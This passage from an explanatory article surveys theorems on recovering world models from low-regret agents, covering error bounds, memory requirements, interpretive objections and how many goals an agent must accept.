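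With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of r, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2r + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and a regret of 1%, this allows a typical error of 0.15. With many lotteries, the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the regret, so halving the error requires cutting the regret to a quarter. The guarantee weakens smoothly as regret grows, but a small regret allows a much larger error than in Richens and Everitt's theorem, where the error grows only in proportion to the regret.

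### What an agent must remember

An agent that can't see everything may have to remember what happened earlier. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but the chance of rain is 80% after one and 20% after the other. An agent whose memory is the same after both must bet the same way, and Nayebi's theorem implies that its average regret over the pair is at least 37.5%. If a tenth of the pairs in a test are like this, its average regret over the whole test is at least 3.75%. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the histories in at least some of these pairs.

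*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka et al., 2026) proves a similar result for an agent that works in several environments without knowing which one it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory there must usually differ between them. For example, the two environments might require different turns at a fork that the agent always reaches after ten steps, with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and the correct turn worth 0.5 more than the wrong one. If the agent is within 0.02 of the optimum in both environments, the total variation distance between its two distributions of memory states at the fork must be at least 0.91, out of a maximum of 1. The guarantee weakens steadily as the agent's shortfall from the optimum grows, and disappears at about 0.23.

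This conclusion is much weaker than saying the agent has a world model, since a single bit of memory could be enough to tell two environments apart. Yamin and colleagues do show that one can decode the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory, but only by assuming that the memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would do on a set of test goals. They don't derive this assumption from low regret.

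They tested their results in a small grid with a fork, where the up and down controls were swapped in one of two versions. An agent without memory reached the right end in only 19% of trials, less than the 50% it could have achieved by guessing. Agents with memory succeeded in 75% to 88%. On the first visit to the fork, their internal states contained no information about the version. After they had tried one branch and come back, a simple classifier could identify the version from those states at least 97% of the time.

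The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. The theorem compares the agent with an optimal agent that knows which version it is in. Nothing in the grid reveals this before the first visit to the fork, so no agent could come close enough to the optimum for the theorem to apply in the grid.

### Is the recovered model inside the agent?

One objection to all these results is that they recover a model from behaviour, which need not come from a distinct internal model. A printed table listing the right button for every k would meet the conditions of the 2025 theorem for the door, even though it does no planning.

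Richens and colleagues accept this. Their theorem shows that an agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent plans with that information or knows it in any deeper sense. They reply that a network's behaviour is a function of its internal activity, so the information must be in that activity in some form. The table also contains the information, because nobody could fill it in correctly without knowing roughly what P is. The recovered probabilities are also close to the true ones, whereas other theorems assign beliefs and utilities to any consistent agent, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

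For some purposes, the form of the information doesn't matter. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe, even if nobody can interpret its network. But the extracted model could leave out rare dangers, as well as things the agent knows but fails to act on because it plans badly.

### How many goals the agent must accept

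The theorems also require the agent to accept a very wide range of goals, including strange ones about pushing a door 50 times. Most agents have narrower jobs. The forum post *how much information does an optimal policy contain about* considers an observer who at first knows nothing about the environment, then sees the whole policy of an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. The policy gives the observer only enough information to specify one action for each state. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model has 1,900 independent probabilities. An agent with one job may need to know very little about how its world works.

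The proof by Richens and colleagues uses far fewer goals than their theorem mentions. It needs only about one goal for each value of k, so about 50 goals are enough to estimate P for the door. Covering all 2,000 transitions in a world with 20 states and five actions would still take about 100,000 goals.

Cifuentes uses much simpler goals. The goal "at most 25 openings in 50 pushes" covers about 6 × 10¹⁴ sequences of results, whereas Cifuentes offers a choice between just two, in which the door either opens r times in a row or stays shut m times in a row. A perfect robot switches from one to the other when P^r equals (1−P)^m. If P is 0.8, for example, seven openings in a row are slightly more likely than one failure, but eight are less likely. For agents that don't choose at random and have a failure rate below one half, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original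 bound.

Lu and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent do well everywhere. They consider one transition at a time and require a low failure rate only on goals that depend on it. An agent that shops online could have an accurate model of the checkout page and a poor one of everything else. With 50 trials, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, their bound on the error is about 0.043. More trials can't reduce it below 0.031, because one of its terms depends only on δ and P.

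Their procedure also takes the true value of P as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can therefore confirm that an agent understands a step the tester already understands, but it can't extract knowledge that only the agent has.
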